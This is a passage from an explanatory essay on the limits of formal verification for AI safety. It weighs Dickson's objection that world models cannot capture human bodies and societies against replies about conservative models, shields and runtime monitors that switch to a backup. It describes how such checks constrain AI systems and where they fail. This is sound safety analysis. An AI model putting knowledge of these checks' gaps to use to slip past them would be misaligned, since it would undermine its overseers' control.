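The best-known objection is that the world model can't be good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay on LessWrong, Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, which only roughly match the physical world. At best, he expects guarantees about approximations of the world over short periods. The threats that worry people most, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail.

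The error bound for plans with a deadline supports part of this. Small errors in the model add up from step to step, so a guarantee for a long plan needs a far more accurate model than most engineers have.

Defenders can reply that the framework guarantees safety only relative to the world model, so a proof doesn't have to describe the world perfectly. The model doesn't have to be exact either, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. The shield for the water tank needed only limits on how fast water could flow in and out, not probabilities. The system can also monitor for events that the model rules out and switch to a backup when it detects one.

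These are good replies for tanks, cars and robot arms, where engineers can measure the limits and leave a margin. The margin makes the system less efficient, as with the robot that had to take the long route on every trip once its model covered a range of values. A warning may also come too late, as it did for the tank at 96 litres. For a chatbot that talks to millions of people, a model that covered everything they might do with its advice would include possible disasters after almost any answer, so the verifier would have to reject nearly every answer.

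Testing doesn't avoid the problem either, because test results are informative only if the world continues to behave as it did during the tests. A proof has the advantage that its assumptions are written down, so a critic can challenge the assumed half-second reaction time directly, but someone still has to measure it.
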